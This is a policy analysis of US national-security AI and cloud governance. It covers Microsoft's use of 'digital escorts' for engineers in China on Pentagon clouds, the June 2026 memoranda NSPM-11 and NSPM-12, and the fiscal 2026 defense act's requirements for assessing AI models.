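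The September announcement sets a general direction but gives little detail. It lists no controls and does not mention DoD Instruction 8510.01, the order that put the six steps into force. Announcing a successor does not by itself cancel that instruction. The authorization to operate remains whether or not the instruction is still in force, because the new construct is meant to keep systems continuously authorized.

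The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the authorization process to AI systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays", ready-made adjustments to its catalogue of controls, for generative models, predictive models, AI agents and AI developers. Both mainly concern security, including threats that older software did not face, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the National Security Agency (NSA), gives more weight to performance. It advises organizations to fully evaluate a new model version, including its accuracy, before putting it into service.

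A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, makes part of this compulsory. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's components must determine the risks of each AI use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor those benchmarks during operation. The logistics command would therefore have to test its assistant's answers, but under a software rule, not as a condition of its security authorization. Harper mentions no minimum scores. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. Congress has separately ordered a security framework for AI.

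### Digital escorts

On July 15, 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon's cloud rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to access such data, and included the line "No Foreign persons may have such access". Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf.

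A job began when an engineer in China filed an online ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. They met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the work, such as a firewall update or a bug fix, and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the federal cloud. Microsoft could therefore say that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". But the engineers still decided what happened on the machines, and the protection depended on whether the escort understood the commands.

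Many escorts apparently lacked the technical skill to judge the foreign engineers' work. In January 2025 the staffing company Insight Global advertised for escorts at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. An escort who worked there told ProPublica that the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. The escort said "we really can't tell" whether the work is malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something harmful, but he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

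Escorting was already an established practice. NIST had long recommended it for uncleared or foreign technicians who repair computers on government premises, but its guidelines called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared. Microsoft moved the practice online, using escorts who largely lacked the technical qualifications.

Cost was the main reason for using escorts. Indy Crowley, who handled the authorization process for Microsoft, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. He said the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government, and escorts became "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using them around June 2016, when it received FedRAMP authorization to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data.

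Microsoft's other safeguards included audit logs, automated code review and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Its spokesperson told Fox News that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the system, called the remaining risk "minimal". These measures would have made an attack harder to hide, although the Insight Global escort doubted that anyone would catch one before it did damage.

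No public evidence shows that any of the engineers stole data or sabotaged a system, or that the arrangement affected an AI model. ProPublica established that the engineers had the opportunity to do harm and that the escorts meant to prevent it often lacked the skills to do so. Microsoft later confirmed a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, ProPublica reported that July. Parts of the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce used this separate service. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond.

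The Pentagon had received a warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people under oath, then closed the case that August and referred it to DISA's management. Yet when ProPublica began asking questions in 2025, a DISA spokesperson replied, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this". The agency later acknowledged that it used escorts "in select unclassified environments". John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said, "I probably should have known about this".

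### What the security plan disclosed

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escorts in its authorization documents and that the government had approved them. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the system security plan that the company had submitted to DISA, dated February 28, 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" explain that a screened operator accompanies any "non-screened personnel" who need access to Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for government customers.

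Microsoft's claim was accurate but incomplete. The company did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China anywhere in the plan, and it did not disclose that the escorts might work for a staffing company. An official could easily have read "non-screened personnel" as American technicians whose background checks were still under way. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Sherman called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

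FedRAMP and the Pentagon both rely on independent companies to assess cloud providers and catch such problems, but each provider chooses and pays its assessor. Microsoft demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the result it wanted. Kratos "vehemently denies" this and points out that an independent industry body accredits and audits it for impartiality.

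An unbiased assessor could also have missed the problem. Kratos described its task as determining "if security controls are documented accurately". An assessor who compared Microsoft's plan with its practice would have found screened escorts accompanying unscreened engineers, as the plan described. To notice the problem, the assessor would have had to ask where those engineers were and what the escorts understood. Kratos did not say whether its staff knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign.

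### The Pentagon's response

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", as ProPublica reported.

The department's actual position was less strict. In August it told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers for infrastructure support "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country of origin, and that they would have view-only access. Microsoft's engineers in India and the European Union also worked on the Pentagon's cloud.

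Late that month, Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". ProPublica notes that such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit of the escort program. He said that Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules, but that it exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

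In September the Pentagon changed its cloud security requirements. According to ProPublica, only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and their escorts "must be technically qualified" in the system concerned. This corrects the weakness in the escorts' qualifications but keeps the escort system. Operators must also log who the escort and the engineer were, the country each came from, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

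Congress wrote the ban on personnel from adversary countries into law in December 2025. ProPublica reported that the defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from directly or indirectly accessing Pentagon cloud systems.

Published accounts differ on whom the ban covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis from shortly before the president signed the act, describes a ban on citizens of those countries, whether or not an American supervises them. The difference affects an operator's staffing, since a Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be covered only under the second description, and an American working in Shanghai only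 under the first.

A "view-only" engineer who helps with repairs without entering commands would still learn about a system's configuration, network architecture and security controls. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), an earlier House draft of the ban, covered gathering this information. The Pentagon's current rules accept that risk for engineers from countries it does not regard as adversaries.

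The act also required the secretary to brief the congressional defence committees on matters including security incidents and how well the controls work, first by June 1, 2026, and then annually for three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 about the status of Hegseth's investigation and audit.

### What a tenant can do about inherited controls

Every tenant on the affected cloud depended on Microsoft's control over maintenance staff. If forty programs inherited that control, their forty authorizing officials all relied on one security plan and one review, so their signatures amounted to a single judgment on this point. Reciprocity spreads any mistake further, because each agency that reuses the assessment also reuses its omissions.

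DISA should test the most important controls in operation and rely less on the operator's description of them. An assessor could, for example, give an escort a harmless script with a misleading name and see whether the escort stops it. Assessors could also use the logs that the Pentagon now requires to pick past sessions at random and check who took part. Making every tenant inspect the operator would be worse, because a tenant such as a logistics command has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to investigate Microsoft, and forty shallow inspections would probably find less than one thorough one.

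Tenants can still ask who can change the platform, from which countries, who employs those people, and whether they could alter the serving software or read stored prompts. Contracts are the place to secure the answers. A guide to Pentagon cloud contracts published by GSA, the government's purchasing agency, covers personnel access, subcontractors and facility inspections, but only as points to consider. In its cloud strategy, the Department of Defense also committed to contracts that require operators to monitor their infrastructure and keep tamper-resistant logs, which help only if someone with the right skills reads them.

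Rules about where data is stored are a poor substitute for such questions. Pentagon purchasing rules generally keep government data inside the United States unless an authorizing official allows an exception. Microsoft could follow such a rule while engineers in China worked on the machines that held the data.

### National security systems after June 2026

On June 12, 2026, President Trump reorganized the oversight of national security systems with NSPM-12, the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (White House, 2026). The memorandum replaces a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, and it covers national security systems in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and civilian departments. It does not cover most systems at Impact Level 4, because unclassified national security systems belong at Level 5.

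The memorandum re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, with a member of the National Security Council staff as chair. Its four members are the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and a deputy to the director of the NSA. The committee sets minimum security requirements for agencies. NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. If the committee knows of or reasonably suspects a threat, it can direct an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system.

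The director of the NSA is the National Manager for these systems. The NSA assesses their security across the government, runs a center that evaluates and certifies it, and sets requirements for keeping classification levels apart. The director can issue emergency directives when a threat is substantial or when intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack. These directives cover systems that others operate for an agency, which would include a commercial classified cloud. But they go to the head of the agency, and the agency would presumably have to use its contract to make the company comply.

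Agency heads are accountable for defending their systems. They must follow the committee's directives, update an inventory of their national security systems every year, give the NSA the information it requests and report serious incidents. The inventory matters because an agency that does not know which of its systems are on a shared cloud cannot tell which of them a fault in that cloud affects. The White House's budget office oversees civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. The memorandum names no specific penalty for an agency that fails in these duties, and it forbids any measure that would impede military or intelligence activities.

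NSPM-12 covers cybersecurity and sets no standard for model performance. The committee's policy on AI governance falls under the White House's separate AI memorandum of June 5.

The White House gave the committee until October 10 to ask cloud operators for recommended settings that agencies can use to secure their own cloud systems. The committee must then judge these recommendations independently. Clouds that support compartmented intelligence missions are exempt, and the CIA negotiates separately over the commercial cloud services it provides to other agencies.

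Recommended settings cover what tenants do on the platform, so they would not have exposed the digital escorts. Rules about who maintains the platform fit better in the committee's general cloud security policy, which dates from May 2022. The White House ordered the committee to identify, by September 10, 2026, the revisions that policy needs, but did not require it to publish them.

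## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It orders them to adopt advanced models quickly, to make sure these models work, and to share computing, data and test methods. It also cancelled the rules President Biden issued in October 2024. Much of the disagreement about NSPM-11 is about how far it replaced those rules.

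### The Biden rules

Biden's White House issued its rules in two documents. The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, set goals and assigned tasks to agencies. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) governed how agencies could use AI in national security systems.

The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not, for example, track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove humans from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. They also could not circulate analysis based solely on AI output without warning its readers, a rule that bears directly on tools that summarize intelligence reports. Agencies could circulate such analysis with a warning, but finished analysis that came solely from AI counted as a "high-impact"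 use.

The framework defined a use as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a model on a shared cloud to read login records and flag employees who might be leaking secrets. The framework listed classifying someone as an insider threat as a high-impact use, so the agency had to complete a set of minimum practices before using the model.

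The agency had to write down the tool's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the supplier would not share its training data, the agency needed at least a description of it. Then it had to test the system in a realistic context, which matters here because leakers are rare. If ten of 50,000 employees are leaking, a model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 500 false accusations. In a test on equal numbers of leakers and honest employees, the same model would be about 95% accurate.

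The framework also required, where practicable, an evaluation by people who had not helped develop the system. The agency had to check whether error rates differed between demographic groups, train the operators, make someone clearly accountable and keep monitoring the tool. Because this tool affects federal employees, the agency generally had to tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision about their jobs.

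An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time if following it would increase risks to safety or rights, gravely damage national security, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also sent the adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. The public would see little beyond an annual count of waivers and any categories that departments added to the lists.

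### What the assurance clause requires

NSPM-11 has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, they should favour commercial and open-source technology and share customized tools with each other where possible.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also carry out "rigorous" testing and evaluation. This testing duty is broader than Biden's 2024 requirement, which made testing compulsory only for high-impact uses and uses that affected federal personnel. The 2024 requirement probably would not have covered an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about repair manuals, but the 2026 one does. The new duty is also much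 vaguer, because the White House does not specify how much testing is enough, who should do it or what happens to a system that fails.

The same pillar limits outside control of AI systems. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that missions depend on. Outsiders also may not "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic.

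The word "capability" makes the clause very hard to satisfy on a shared platform. A contract can forbid a cloud company to switch off a server, but a company that controls the power and the login system is always able to do it. Taken literally, the clause would rule out every cloud that the government does not run itself. The White House can hardly have intended this, since it also wants agencies to work closely with industry. A more workable reading is that agencies should remove the capability where they can and rely on contracts elsewhere. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, a model's supplier cannot enter the accounts that hold the model and so cannot switch it off there, although Amazon could. OpenAI keeps more control in its classified deployment for the Pentagon, because it runs its own safety filters.

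The wording also leaves unclear whether government approval permits disabling a system or only modifying it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says approval permits both. It also omits the word "materially", which would require approval for every small update. The memorandum includes the word but doesn't define it. New weights are surely a material change. Corrections to serving software are harder to classify, and one in August 2025 exposed the compiler bug that spoiled some of Claude's answers.

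The clause also does not specify whose approval counts. If forty tenants share a platform, the operator could get approval for an update from one federal office without the tenants knowing. A tenant that wants notice of changes still has to require it in its own contract.

### Accountability, and contracts the government must end

Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not build ideological bias into AI and may not use it for censorship or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, which already prohibited unlawful surveillance. Biden's framework went further in places. For instance, it prohibited agencies from using AI to infer someone's emotional state from data about them unless they had a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting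 staff.

NSPM-11 is more specific about suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. This could affect many tenants at once, since suppliers often reach classified networks through another company's platform. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example to keep a testing arrangement going, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements.

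The reporting rule sets the only 30-day limit in NSPM-11. The memorandum sets no 30-day deadline for adopting new models, although it is sometimes credited with one. It gave agencies 120 days to review and update their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

### The missing governance policy and the classified annex

NSPM-11 leaves detailed rules on AI use to a separate policy. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the head of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 90 days to issue that policy, with requirements for implementation and reporting. They must make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, such as OMB's memorandum M-25-21.

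M-25-21 dates from April 2025 and covers AI outside national security systems. It defines its own category of high-impact uses, which agencies must test before deployment, assess for impact and monitor. If the committee followed it closely, much of Biden's structure would return, but the words "to the extent appropriate" allow the committee to leave out whatever it considers unsuitable for military or intelligence work. By December 2026 there was no public sign of the committee's policy.

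Its absence matters because the president rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on the day he signed NSPM-11, three months before the replacement was due. It is unclear whether the agencies' own AI rules, written to carry out Biden's framework, lapsed too. NSPM-11 directs agencies to "update" their policies once the new guidance arrives, which suggests that the old ones stay in force until then. In late August, the website of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) still listed the 2024 framework, which the president had cancelled in June, as a resource for teams assessing AI projects.

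A classified annex, which may contain rules on assurance, was due at the same time. NSM-25 also had one, so the annex does not indicate greater secrecy. The public text defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, but none of its orders uses the term. The annex may use it, or the drafters may have cut a clause and left its definition in. The public memorandum does not make any official responsible for responding when a shared model fails.

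### The computing roadmap and the test range

NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and the OMB director 90 days to develop a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across all national security agencies, so the roadmap was due on September 3. Small Wars Journal (2026) incorrectly gives the deadline as 120 days. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities that can run the next generation of AI systems at scale. The White House set no size, location or opening date for the facilities and did not define "high security".

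The roadmap will need a rule for dividing scarce chips. Suppose three agencies share 10,000 chips, and each needs 2,000 on an ordinary day but 5,000 in a crisis. Sharing works well if their crises come at different times, because each can borrow the others' idle chips. A war would probably raise demand from all three at once, to 15,000 chips. Whether access is "adequate" would then depend on whose work has priority, which the agencies would need to settle beforehand.

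The plan should also avoid putting every agency's tools in one vulnerable place. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, recommends three kinds of redundancy for critical systems: copies in different locations, capacity held in reserve, and duplicates that do not share vulnerabilities. It lists supercomputing for AI and technologies for high-security computing among the country's critical technologies. It also calls for agencies to coordinate plans for their research facilities and share costs. The strategy does not mention NSPM-11 or its roadmap, but it appeared before the roadmap was due. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-12, the cybersecurity memorandum of June 12, says the memorandum also encourages shared services in national security systems as an efficient use of taxpayers' money.

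The roadmap should also provide for an AI test range, where systems can be tried under realistic conditions before anyone depends on them. NSPM-11 does not specify a design. A useful range would have the same chips and serving software as the classified platforms, realistic documents, and people who play the adversary. NSM-25 offers a partial blueprint. It directed the National Nuclear Security Administration to develop infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations that staff would regularly update, an interface for human attackers, and technical and legal tools for bringing in suppliers' models quickly. Those tests were meant to measure whether a model could help someone create nuclear or radiological dangers, whereas a range for agencies' own tools would have to measure how well the tools do their jobs.

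Small tenants would gain the most from a shared range, because few could afford their own realistic copy of a classified platform. The range's results would be less useful wherever it differed from the platform in service. For example, Anthropic's 2025 faults affected some platforms far more than others, so a range with only one type of chip could easily have missed them.

The government has a separate, voluntary program for testing new models. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an executive order of June 2 has the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to qualify and lets developers submit them for review before public release. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA wants access to all AI models, but that its deputy director did not disclose which companies were taking part. These reviews look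 for flaws in a supplier's model and cannot establish whether the system an agency deploys gives good answers.

### Sharing data and models between networks

NSPM-11 gave the director of national intelligence, the defence and energy secretaries, and the director of the NSA 120 days to start joint exchanges of AI data and models. Agencies should be able to reach the exchanges from several "enclaves" (separately protected parts of a network) and use them for tasks that many agencies have in common.

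Suppose the Navy has trained a model to recognize ships in satellite images, and an intelligence agency wants to use it. Without an exchange, the agency might pay for a second model and label many of the same images again. The Navy could instead deposit the model's weights in an exchange, along with a description of the training data, the test results and a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The agency would check the fingerprint, load the weights on its own platform and test the model again, because a model that finds large warships in the Pacific may miss small smuggling boats in the Caribbean.

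Moving a model onto a more highly classified network mainly requires checking that it is safe to bring in. Moving it to a less classified network is harder, because a model can reveal parts of its training data. NSM-25 warned of such "data spillage" from models trained on classified information and then used on networks not allowed to hold it. Engineers have no reliable way to inspect a model's weights and confirm that they contain no classified information. The cautious approach is to classify the weights as highly as the most sensitive data used to train them, which would keep many models off less classified networks.

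An exchange also spreads mistakes. If the Navy later discovers that an adversary tampered with its training images, or if an agency turns out to have collected the data unlawfully, every agency with a copy needs to know. Biden's framework required departments to have policies for models trained on inaccurate or improperly obtained information. NSPM-11's public text does not repeat this requirement, so the officials who design the exchanges would have to add a register of copies and a way to recall a model.

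### The assurance strategy and the test methods

Sections 5(e) and 5(f) of NSPM-11 assign named officials two assurance tasks, both due within 120 days.

Section 5(e) of NSPM-11 orders the director of national intelligence, the defence secretary and the NSA director to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. Four senior White House officials review the strategy before publication. It comes with guidance on "baseline AI security practices". NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, which leaves out the accuracy of answers.

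Section 5(f) covers performance more clearly. It orders the defence secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the director of national intelligence to submit standardized methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation, including methods for "conformity verification" and "sustainment" of high-security AI systems. The memorandum does not define either term, but they normally mean checking that a system matches its specification and keeping it in working order. Tenants on shared platforms need both, because an operator's updates can change the system they use.

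Common methods would also let agencies reuse one another's results. Suppose two agencies test the same summarizing tool. One counts a summary as wrong if it omits any important fact and finds errors in 12% of summaries. The other counts only false statements and finds errors in 2%. A third agency could not tell from these figures whether the tool was good enough. With a common method, agencies could accept one another's performance tests much as they already accept security assessments. Standardizing how agencies write and mark their own questions would be better than giving them all a single fixed set, because suppliers could train their models to answer a fixed set.

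Neither section provides new money. The whole memorandum is subject to the funds Congress appropriates, as NSM-25 was, and the White House repeats this condition for the test range. Officials can write a strategy within existing budgets, but a range with its own AI chips would be expensive.

### Orders and deadlines

The 90-day orders were due on September 3, 2026, and the 120-day orders on October 3. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that officials may or may not have carried out an order, publicly or in secret.

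| Order | Responsible officials | Deadline | Known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance policy for national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB director | September 3 | No public sign found |
| Updated directive on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | September 3 | No public sign found |
| Classified annex | None named | September 3 | Unconfirmed |
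| Computing roadmap, including high-security facilities | President's science adviser; OMB director | September 3 | No public sign found |
| AI test range | As for the roadmap | None of its own | No public sign found |
| Faster procurement of advanced models | Defence secretary; director of national intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence units | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Partnerships to help AI companies secure their technology | Defence and energy secretaries; director of national intelligence; NSA director | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
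| Data and model exchanges | Defence and energy secretaries; director of national intelligence; NSA director | October 3, to start | Unconfirmed |
| Joint assurance strategy | Defence secretary; director of national intelligence; NSA director | October 3, for White House review | Unconfirmed |
| Standardized test methods | Defence secretary, through the NSA director; director of national intelligence | October 3, for White House review | Unconfirmed |

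Officials may have met the deadline even though no document is public. The White House did not require them to publish the roadmap, and the test methods may be classified.

### How well the main readings fit the text

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, argues that NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements instead of trading one for the other. The text partly supports him, since it makes both adoption and assurance mandatory and set the same deadline for the orders on faster procurement and on test methods. But it does not require a system to pass its tests before an agency deploys it, as it would if speed and safeguards were strictly joint requirements. For high-impact uses, Biden's framework required an agency to confirm through testing that the system would work as intended, "or else the agency should not use the AI system".

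Nguyen interprets the standard as requiring tests before deployment and a way to cut off a system that goes wrong. This is sensible, but the memorandum never specifies when testing must happen. He also expects independent evaluation, which the public text does not mention. He contrasts the new in-house testing with Biden's use of NIST, which led voluntary safety testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). But NSM-25 explicitly left agencies to judge whether a model suited their own national security work, so less has changed here than Nguyen suggests.

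Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees "more continuity than change". He has some stake in the comparison because, as Breaking Defense notes, he helped write the Biden-era policies. He is largely right about shared computing. NSM-25 had already directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build facilities for frontier AI where appropriate. It also called for steps to let several agencies share general-purpose AI and its infrastructure, with controls on sensitive data, and for the NSA director to issue minimum security guidance. Both memoranda also emphasize a responsible human chain of command. Much less continuity is visible in the rules on individual uses, because NSPM-11's public text lists no high-impact uses and sets no minimum practices.

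Horowitz doubts that the administration will carry out what NSPM-11 says about accountability. He thinks such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that this White House has acted as if executive power had no limits. NSPM-11 also gives outsiders fewer ways to check than Biden's framework did. Biden's framework required departments to publish their number of waivers and privacy officers to report at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as possible. NSPM-11 leaves reporting on AI use to the governance policy, which has not yet appeared.

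In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says that NSPM-11 offers no substitute for the framework's prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. That is correct for the public text. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights protect noncitizens too. The objection is fair, but the memorandum also requires all AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, without limiting this to citizens.

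EPIC goes too far in claiming that most of NSPM-11 works against protecting rights. Many of the memorandum's orders concern computing, hiring and testing, and its testing requirement covers more systems than the one in Biden's memorandum. EPIC also does not discuss the order to write a governance policy, which could restore some of the lost protections.

Michael Klare concludes almost the opposite, that NSPM-11 marks a more cautious approach. He compares it mainly with Trump's 2025 directives, which focused on removing regulation and did not include the testing requirement. If the memorandum is instead compared with the 2024 framework, EPIC's reading fits the public text better where a model's output affects particular people, such as the employees flagged as possible leakers. Until the governance policy appears, their protection depends on general law and whatever rules their agency has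 kept.

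## What Congress requires: the defense acts for 2026 and 2027

Only Congress can repeal a statute, so a president can't cancel one in a day the way Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum. Congress sets most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that authorizes the Pentagon's programs and governs how it runs them. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess its most widely used AI systems by January 2028 and to write security rules for the companies that build and host AI. The fiscal 2027 act was still two competing bills on December 9, 2026.

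The 2026 provisions described here apply to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA but not the CIA. If both agencies used the same tool on the same cloud, the act would require only the NSA to assess it.

### The assessment framework

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) contains the main testing requirement. Congress told the defense secretary to set up a "cross-functional team", a temporary group from several offices, under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The members represent the information and AI officers of the military services and the combatant commands, the services' heads of purchasing, and the department's research chief. Congress did not name the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who independently judges whether weapons work, or DISA, which authorizes the clouds, but the secretary may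 add both.

The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, rules for documenting how developers made a model, and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set "time periods for validating" models, which could mean how long a check may take or how long its result remains valid. The second meaning would be more useful on a shared platform, where an operator's updates can invalidate an old result.

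Congress also wants procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments. The procedures would extend reciprocity, which the Pentagon already practises for security, to model performance.

The team must match the level of assessment to "ultimate use case-based risk", which Congress did not define. Presumably the team should test the same model more rigorously for more dangerous jobs. Suppose one tenant uses a model to sort travel claims and another uses it to warn ships of incoming missiles. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable for travel claims, 300 correct answers in a row would be enough, as with the mechanics' assistant. If the warning system may miss only one missile in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 simulated attacks without a miss. They would also have to test it in bad weather, with jammed sensors and against decoys.

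Congress set no performance thresholds of its own. In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find this understandable, because statutory thresholds can quickly become outdated and are hard to change. But they think Congress should have given more guidance on terms it left undefined, such as the "governance structures" that the team must also create.

By January 1, 2027, the secretary must designate "functional leads", Pentagon organizations that take charge of AI in their fields. A medical command might lead on diagnostic tools, since its doctors know which mistakes are dangerous. The chief digital and AI officer leads on business systems and issues guidance on commercial models for the whole department.

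The framework is due on June 1, 2027, and the secretary must finish assessing all "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028, 214 days later. If the Pentagon had 100 major systems, it would have to complete an assessment about every two days. Some of this work could start early, but assessors cannot apply the performance standards until they are written.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the timetable may be too slow. They also find it unclear how the team's guidelines for future models will fit with the faster procurement that Trump ordered in June 2026. The Pentagon could easily deploy several generations of models before it has a standard way to assess them. Even after 2028, section 1533 does not prohibit using a system that fails its assessment or never receives one.

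### Which systems are "major"

An AI system must meet three conditions to count as major. First, it must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that agencies rate as high-impact or whose compromise would have a "serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people. Second, it must have at least 500 users in the department each year. Third, it must support military operations, training or planning, or another function of the department, such as personnel management. Systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation are exempt until they enter operational use.

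The harm condition is easier to meet than the term "high-impact" suggests. NIST's rating standard uses "serious adverse effect" to define moderate harm, so many ordinary systems that hold sensitive records would meet the condition. Whether a system qualifies will often depend on its number of users, as three hypothetical systems show.

| | Department-wide chatbot | Targeting aid | Laboratory prototype |
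|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts text and searches staff files | Picks out possible targets in drone video | Plans ship repairs in trials |
| Users a year | 300,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Could compromise cause serious harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least 500 users? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Used only for research or testing? | No | No | Yes |
| Major system? | Yes | No | No |

The chatbot counts as major because it can access staff files. If it answered questions only about published regulations and stored nothing sensitive, it might not meet the condition about harm and so might not require the assessment, despite its 300,000 users.

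The prototype is exempt even though it has more than 500 users. It would lose the exemption and become a major system as soon as a fleet used it to schedule real repairs. Congress did not require the Pentagon to complete the assessment before that first operational use.

The targeting aid is not major, although its mistakes could kill people. Its status is less clear if it runs on shared government compute, where it and the chatbot might send their requests to the same model. In that case, the aid has 60 users if the Pentagon counts the users of each application, but it belongs to a system with more than 300,000 if the Pentagon counts the users of the model. Congress did not specify which count to use.

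Counting by application would leave a large gap. If forty tenants each had 60 users, 2,400 people would depend on the same model, but none of the tenants' tools would be major. Counting by model would close this gap but could produce a single assessment that left out each tenant's instructions, documents and settings. The Pentagon would do better to assess the shared model and platform once, then separately assess every application whose errors could do serious harm.

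### Dangerous systems with few users

Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the Pentagon's most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, who use them for highly consequential purposes. They think the exemptions for small and experimental systems arguably cover the Pentagon's own most advanced AI work, where the stakes could be highest and monitoring hardest. They want Congress to ask how the department will assess these systems and to require standards for them if necessary.

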